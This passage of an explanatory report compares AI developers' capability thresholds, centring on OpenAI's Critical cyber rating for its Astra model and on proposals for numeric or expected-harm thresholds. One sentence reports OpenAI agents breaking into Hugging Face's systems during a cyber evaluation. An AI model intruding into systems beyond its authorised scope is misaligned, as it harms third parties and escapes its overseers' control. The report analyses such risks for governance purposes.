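- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
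- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of 2021, for example.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it begins.

OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

The second criterion can exclude even a severe danger if it is hard to test. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it moved nuclear risks to a list for further research, where they have no High or Critical level.

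OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the risks don't fit the criteria and often need solutions from society as a whole. It didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, though slow damage to public debate would hardly count as instantaneous. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as "a critical risk". A reader who knew the levels could easily have concluded that OpenAI had once rated mass manipulation Critical.

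### What each level requires

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm | Creates a meaningful risk of a new way, with "no ready precedent" |
| During development | Security controls, for example to protect the model from theft | Safeguards too; OpenAI halts development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard |
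| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks that it sets in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results along with other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. The group makes a "holistic judgment" instead of relying on the pass marks alone, so High and Critical remain qualitative thresholds.

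The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they choose, appoints its members and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. In August 2026 it was unclear who was doing the underlying work. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

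### The cyber definitions, clause by clause

Each cyber level offers two routes, joined by a capitalised "OR":

| Level | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws and writes working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal |

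An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened system is one its owners have made difficult to attack. To reach High, the model also has to remove a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out.

Because "OR" joins the two clauses, a model that can write exploits but can't plan an attack on a company can be Critical, and so can a model with the opposite strengths. Two raters might agree on Critical while disagreeing about whether each clause is met. A software maker would want to know whether to prepare for many newly discovered flaws or for skilful intruders, but the level doesn't show which clause applies.

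The "OR" also makes the level easier to reach than either clause alone. Suppose a rater thinks each Critical clause has a 40% chance of applying. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The rater should then think the model is more likely than not to be Critical, even though neither clause is likely to apply on its own. In practice, a model that meets one clause is probably more likely to meet the other, so the figure would be between 40% and 64%.

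By contrast, the requirements within the first Critical clause must all hold. The exploits have to work, cover every severity, affect many systems, defeat hardened and critical ones, and need no human help. A rater who is 90% sure of each point, and again treats the five as independent, should be only 59% sure of the whole clause.

Several of the words could divide careful raters:

- **"Reasonably hardened"** might describe a small firm that installs its updates, or only a bank with its own security team.
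- **"Operationally relevant"** presumably means that a real attacker would find the flaw useful, but that depends on the attacker. A flaw in an obscure program is worthless to most criminals and invaluable to a spy whose target uses it.
- **"Many hardened real-world critical systems"** has no number. "Critical" could mean power stations and hospitals, or any software that millions of people rely on.
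- **"All severity levels"** might require examples of minor, moderate and serious flaws, or simply mean that the model can handle even the worst ones.

The boundary between the levels also depends on small differences in wording. Both definitions include end-to-end attacks, but such attacks meet the Critical definition only if the targets are "hardened" instead of "reasonably hardened", the strategy is "novel", and the model works from a high-level goal. Avalanche forecasters have a similar problem with "some" and "many", but they make that distinction every day, while OpenAI has had very few occasions to apply its own.

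### Two precautionary ratings of High

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in that category. A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

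The framework describes the kind of tests OpenAI used at the time, which covered the information someone would need at five stages, from the idea for a biological weapon to its release, and whether a model could use tools such as online ordering. Like Anthropic's written tests, they couldn't show whether a novice would succeed in the laboratory. An outsider who saw good results could have agreed that some doubt was justified, but couldn't have worked out the rating, because the framework doesn't specify how much doubt is enough for a precautionary High.

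In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though new models could reach High in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and made it the first to be treated as High in that area, again as a precaution.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published three months later to meet legal requirements, helps explain such ratings. Some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't confirm that it has. An outsider who knew the pass marks could therefore have predicted the precautionary rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, but couldn't have told whether the model met the definition, and OpenAI hadn't claimed to know this either.

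### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out cyber abilities at the higher level, Critical, in its unreleased model Astra. It based this judgement on a few days of preliminary tests and on expert assessments, but published no scores, so outsiders had to take the judgement on trust.

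OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of doubt. For Astra, it imposed stricter controls but did not apply the higher label. A reader comparing the two announcements might reasonably think that OpenAI was less sure about Astra, but in both cases it had said that it couldn't rule out the higher level.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and gave some of the evidence:

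| Test | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws | 100% | The flaws weren't zero-days, and Astra might have seen the answers in training |
| An internal version with 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | Far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model rated High; Astra also found and used two zero-days | All 20 flaws were in one piece of software |
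| Expert-led attack on a hardened browser | Astra took control of the computer when the browser opened a file | How much the experts helped |
| Expert-led attack on a hardened operating system | Astra went from an ordinary account to full control | How much the experts helped |

This is strong evidence for High and reasonable evidence for Critical. An outsider could conclude that Astra finds unknown flaws in well-defended software and turns them into working attacks. But a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems, and OpenAI reported no attacks on power stations or hospitals. The results also don't cover minor flaws. OpenAI presumably has more evidence than it published, and it can't safely describe unrepaired flaws in detail. Even so, an outsider would have to read "many" and "critical systems" generously to reach the same rating.

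OpenAI restated both clauses accurately but didn't specify which one Astra met. Its plain-language summary mentions flaws "across many well-protected systems", which suggests Astra met the first. But the summary is less strict than the definition, because it leaves out "all severity levels" and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to choose the targets and step in twice would satisfy the summary but not a strict reading of the definition.

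One of the most relevant events for the second clause, which didn't involve Astra, happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI hadn't rated any of its models Critical at that point. A strict rater might say that the agents had carried out a real attack from start to finish, so their model deserved a Critical rating. Another might say that the target wasn't hardened enough or the strategy wasn't novel. The definition also refers to "the model", so it's unclear how to count an attack by many agents working together.

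A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, bears more directly on this clause. It uses a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best public indication of the multi-step ability that developers describe in their cyber thresholds, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. A model that completed every step would have carried out an end-to-end attack. But every model starts from the same entry point, which leaves less room for a "novel" strategy, and someone would still have to judge whether the network was "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened". The number of steps a model completes doesn't convert into one of OpenAI's levels.

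### Did OpenAI do what Critical requires?

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the 2025 text describes safeguards only for High, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out soon after the framework's release.

When OpenAI couldn't rule out in August that Astra had reached Critical, it paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls, while other work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical.

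OpenAI could argue that it no longer had to halt because it had specified the new controls. A critic could reply that the company had never published a Critical standard to measure them against. *Path to Astra* sets two aims, to "robustly prevent" criminals from misusing the model and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions it takes by itself, but gives no numerical target for either. In tests of tricks for getting around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework doesn't specify what refusal rate would be enough.

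OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released Astra with limits. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Ordinary users got stricter checks, and OpenAI warned that these might interrupt harmless tasks.

In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla classed all of them as high severity. The model also helped the researchers write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

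Mozilla's classification gives outsiders a judgement from someone other than OpenAI, which they lacked for Astra. The numbers are also much larger. But the evidence still covers many flaws in two products, whereas the definition requires many systems. Researchers also took part in the work, so it is unclear whether the "without human intervention" condition was met. Because Critical is the top level, OpenAI cannot use its levels to show whether GPT-6 Cyber is more dangerous than Astra, or by how much.

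### How the press read "Critical"

Journalists mostly reported the abilities correctly but often described the level as a measure of risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk, "the first time any model has posed such a risk". But OpenAI had said that Astra was the first of its own models to reach a certain level of ability. A competitor's model could have had the same ability without OpenAI rating it. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a notice for computer security staff in Thailand, likewise refers to the "highest cybersecurity risk level", but then describes the ability accurately.

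The distinction matters because OpenAI was announcing a release. OpenAI meant that Astra could do very dangerous things without safeguards, but that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it. Someone who reads "critical risk" will probably think that OpenAI released a product it considered critically dangerous.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion. Its levels did measure risk in 2023. Another OpenAI document now defines Critical as a capability threshold, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same wording for the highest of its three "risk tiers".

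Some reports also misstated Astra's status or the framework's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* appeared in August, when OpenAI had said only that Astra might meet the threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" such capabilities, but listed persuasion among the areas the framework covers, more than a year after OpenAI had removed it.

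"Critical" is also the top severity label for a computer security flaw in CVSS. CNA's report uses the word for both GPT-6 Cyber and 304 of the Linux findings, so readers have to work out that calling the model Critical doesn't mean it has a critical flaw.

These are only a handful of reports, and they don't show how readers understood them. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about OpenAI's levels as the Simon Fraser researchers did about avalanche levels.

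### The rewriting of the framework

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical, but it rated Astra under the 2025 definitions. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework and described a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, while eWeek wrote that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

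By the end of November OpenAI does not appear to have published new definitions of High or Critical. The wording had changed only in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The legal version nevertheless differs in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
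|---|---|---|
| Cyber levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3, with tier 1 for models that give more limited help |
| The level equivalent to High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Does so in a way that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Scale of harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | For example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
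| Persuasion | Not covered | Covered as "harmful manipulation", but without defined tiers |

A model that substantially helped only a large, state-backed team could be rated High under one document but fall below tier 2 under the other. The lower tier that OpenAI had found useless in 2025 also exists again, at least for legal purposes.

The exact words may now have legal consequences, and a court might one day have to decide what "hardened" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The paper assesses twelve companies' frameworks and finds that vague commitments often make it hard to tell whether a developer has kept them.

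OpenAI has been adding requirements that don't depend on the levels. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it, whatever level the model has reached. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release, and says the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

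The levels can't explain that decision. OpenAI released Astra at Critical and held back its successor, so the public can no longer infer much from a model's level about whether OpenAI will release it.

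## From different wordings to common or numeric thresholds

OpenAI's levels can't be compared directly with other developers' thresholds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in December 2025 that of twelve companies' safety policies, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Anterola and colleagues, who cite these counts, point out that the thresholds still differ in the dangers they cover and how specific they are. Companies also often rely on private tests, so an outsider can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

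### Ability or expected harm

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its safety framework (September 2025), a model reaches its one level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is similar but concerns help given to people with low to medium resources. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that its model Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached that level.

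OpenAI's High threshold depends instead on what a model can do. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies meets it, even if the model adds little expected harm because defenders use it to fix the flaws before attackers can exploit them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it.

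### A cyber threshold in dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose translating the companies' different thresholds into expected harm. For each route an attacker might take, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the same product for a world without AI, then add up the routes:

$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left( N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0} \right)$$

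Here $N$ is the number of attempts on route $j$, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm if it does. The superscript 0 marks the values without AI.

Their worked example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten routes. They then assume that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public online service:

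| Route | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Harm per success | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account details | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
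| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four more sophisticated routes | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% for attacks on large companies comes from the model's 6 completions in 10 on the simulated network.

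The researchers then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access and larger or smaller for other kinds of release. For vetted users it varies by route, because an ordinary fraudster is less likely to pass the checks than a government spy posing as a customer.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
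| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

For comparison, they use $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. If the public has access, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure to bring it below that figure. With the adjustment, the same model can be rated acceptable for vetted customers and unacceptable as a free download, which isn't possible with a threshold based only on ability.

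### What the figure can support

Anterola and colleagues stress that the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. They chose the values for the ten routes so that the total came to $500 billion, and they have no source for the release factors. The 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access would exceed $1 billion, which holds across the whole range.

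Even that comparison is strained, because the $1 billion in the California law refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Almost two million successful phishing attacks cause great harm, but they aren't the kind of catastrophe AI developers' thresholds describe. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

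The small crimes also make the total a poor guide to a model's ability. The calculation gives about $49.9 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. A limit of $1 billion would not distinguish between the three, because all of them exceed it.

Other reasonable choices change the total considerably:

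- **Existing attackers:** The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers on the first six routes succeeded at the same higher rates, the total would be about $164 billion.
- **Success against large companies:** Multiplying estimates for each step of an attack gives a success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%. Using that rate would cut the harm on the two large-company routes from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.
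- **Defence:** The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If it prevented three-quarters of the extra harm on the first four routes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### Counting completed attacks

For cyber, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to add safeguards once its model can complete the simulated network attack at all within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). This threshold doesn't use the dollar figure. They prefer it to a cut-off such as 5% because that would be harder to defend, and they point out that no model had completed the attack before 2026. The fixed limit matters because models do better with more tokens, and nobody has yet found where this improvement stops.

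To avoid relying on one lucky run, the researchers require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But their method of calculating the interval puts the lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so in practice the rule requires only one completion. With one success in ten attempts, for instance, the lower end is about 0.25%.

Chance could easily decide the result for a model near the boundary. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Two evaluators who each ran ten attempts on it would reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time, even with the same test and rule. With 100 attempts, this model would nearly always succeed at least once, but a model with a 1% completion rate would also have a 63% chance of crossing the threshold. The number of attempts is therefore part of the definition,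 and the researchers say that evaluators must fix it in advance.

Still, this disagreement is easier to deal with than one about "reasonably hardened targets", because evaluators can calculate how often it will happen and reduce it by running more attempts.

The researchers also propose higher thresholds, for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into hardened targets. They name tests for these abilities but don't set passing scores, so evaluators would still have to interpret the thresholds' wording.

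They also judge that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. This is a useful outside reading of a company's threshold, but only one. They don't test whether the companies' wording or their own rule would lead separate evaluators to agree when given the same evidence.

### Why biology has no number

Researchers can correct a bad estimate about cybercrime because there are records of attempts and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record, so nobody can check an estimate of how often people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't calculate an expected number of casualties.

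They do describe how to estimate the chance of success. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning to release, so the overall chance comes from multiplying the chances at each stage. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of managing everything after that. Perfect advice on planning would double the overall chance, but only from 0.5% to 1%. Current models help most with information, while practical work remains the main obstacle. That protection may not last. The researchers cite evidence that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening some of the practical barriers.

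The most relevant tests are Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory protocols. Anthropic had set a warning level of twice the score that people achieve without the model. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise. The numerical threshold is of little use if the trials are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

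Anterola and colleagues suggest what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates, including the uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if, for example, the chance of success doubled at the 90th percentile of the results and the increase came from the practical stages. These expert estimates don't exist yet.

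The three companies already word their lower biological thresholds similarly, but that may not mean much. Anthropic said in April 2026 that many existing models would meet its threshold for new kinds of weapon if the wording were taken literally.

### Five times the usual pace

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research that a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

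They derive this from the companies' own definitions. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which they take to mean three. Three months at that speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's refers to twice the usual pace, and a year at that speed also produces 12 extra months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit either of the other definitions.

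To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If $C_n$ is the score of a company's latest leading model and $t_n$ its release date, the rate of progress since an earlier leading model is:

$$r = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of leading models back, chosen so that the two releases are at least three months apart.

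On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about 134 days later, in April 2026. That is about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the usual rate of about 16, which was based on two earlier Claude models, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold.

The two companies' definitions match only at the speeds in the example. If progress continued at 2.7 times the usual pace for a year, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but never reach the common one. That may be acceptable for a minimum standard, since companies could keep stricter thresholds, but regulators who used only the common threshold could miss a long period of rapid acceleration.

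The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration, because a company might have sped up by buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress makes other AI dangers more urgent whatever the cause. Their threshold is also backward-looking, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

### Whether to use numbers

Much of the debate combines two separate choices, whether a threshold should measure ability or harm and whether it should be in words or numbers. All four combinations exist or have been proposed:

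| | In words | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | OpenAI's High in cybersecurity | At least one completed attack on a simulated network |
| **Risk of harm** | Google DeepMind's cyber level | At most one catastrophic aircraft failure per billion flight-hours |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the aviation limit, a US rule, as an example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They argue that AI developers should also set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Such a limit concerns what the public cares about, and it can use the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

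Their main argument against numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about likely attackers. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and a precise-looking figure may make a convenient guess more convincing.

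Using numbers doesn't settle what is acceptable, either. Limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. People who disagree about how much safety is worth will choose different numbers, just as they interpret "severe" differently.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise developers to use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on those thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level. Risk estimates could also inform a decision directly, but shouldn't determine it until they become more reliable.

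The cyber example supports this advice. The dollar total far exceeded the reference point for every model, while the simulated attack distinguished Mythos Preview from earlier models. But the risk calculation showed why the type of release matters, which the attack test alone couldn't do.

A group of experts convened at Oxford was more favourable to numbers. Their paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), recommends sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm wherever researchers can model it. It identifies cybersecurity as the best candidate because the field has established methods and many recorded incidents, and because small AI-assisted attacks will probably provide data before large ones happen. Where numbers aren't possible, it recommends using descriptions of harmful scenarios, and where those don't work either, capability thresholds.

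Their example uses a grid of likelihood and severity, on which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. This is a risk matrix, so it could have the faults Cox described, although raters would at least know from the numbers on the axes where the categories begin.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety margin below each boundary, with a wider margin where measurements are less certain and where the danger is greater. Such a margin would work much like Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule. But setting it requires a rough estimate of the measurement error, and Anthropic dropped its own numerical margin in 2024.

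The reasons for describing abilities in words are mostly practical. Developers can test a model's abilities before anyone has misused it, and a description can cover an ability that has no good test yet. A company that waited for a reliable number might have no threshold when it needed one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the special difficulty of preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged".

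### When everyone passes the test

A benchmark score could serve as a compromise because it is a number and measures ability directly, but a company's next model may exceed it. The AI developer xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence but don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds.

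Benchmarks also become too easy. The best models score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a company had set its threshold at 80%, every leading model would now cross it, and the scores would hardly distinguish a model just over the threshold from a much more dangerous one. The company could switch to a harder test, but someone would then have to decide which score on the new test represented the same ability as 80% on the old one.

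Even naming a benchmark may not be enough to identify the threshold. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce real software flaws. The best success rate that Anterola and colleagues cite for the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset in OpenAI's own test setup. Two companies that both write "50% on CyberGym" could therefore be setting very different thresholds.

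### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%). OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not its 2026 rewrite.

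Numerical thresholds were rare. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on dangerous abilities, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift that meant. OpenAI did better because its definition of AI self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

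The companies also rarely said how much risk they would accept. xAI said it wanted to prevent misuse that caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no company combined a severity with a probability. Google DeepMind scored 10% for describing its risk tolerance because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Its cyber threshold may mention expected harm, but even an evaluator who calculated that harm exactly wouldn't know whether it was enough to reach the threshold.

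These scores measure how closely the frameworks follow the researchers' idea of good practice. Some criteria give credit specifically for numbers, so low marks on them can't show that numbers work better than words. The researchers also assessed whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for a numerical threshold that was far too high to prevent harm.

The scoring has some of the same problems as the thresholds. A criterion gets 25% if a company has "partially addressed" it and 50% if it has "moderately addressed" it, and the researchers admit that evaluators could disagree about which applies. Because the overall scores average ranked categories, a one-point difference, such as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, means very little.

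For each criterion, one researcher gave the initial score, then two others reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show how often the researchers would have agreed if they had worked separately. They published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so a second team could repeat the scoring.

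### What the law requires

The law sets some numeric thresholds, but not for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Two people with the same training records should agree on whether a model exceeds that figure. But Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend using it only to decide which models need a closer look.

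Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk management criteria. Caputo and colleagues note that a March 2025 draft also called for risk tiers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets numbers for the harm, but developers still decide which model capabilities would make that harm likely enough to require action.

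Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a common threshold. This may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to act when its model completes a particular simulated attack, but if the promise is to act on "meaningful uplift", the regulator first has to prove what that phrase means.
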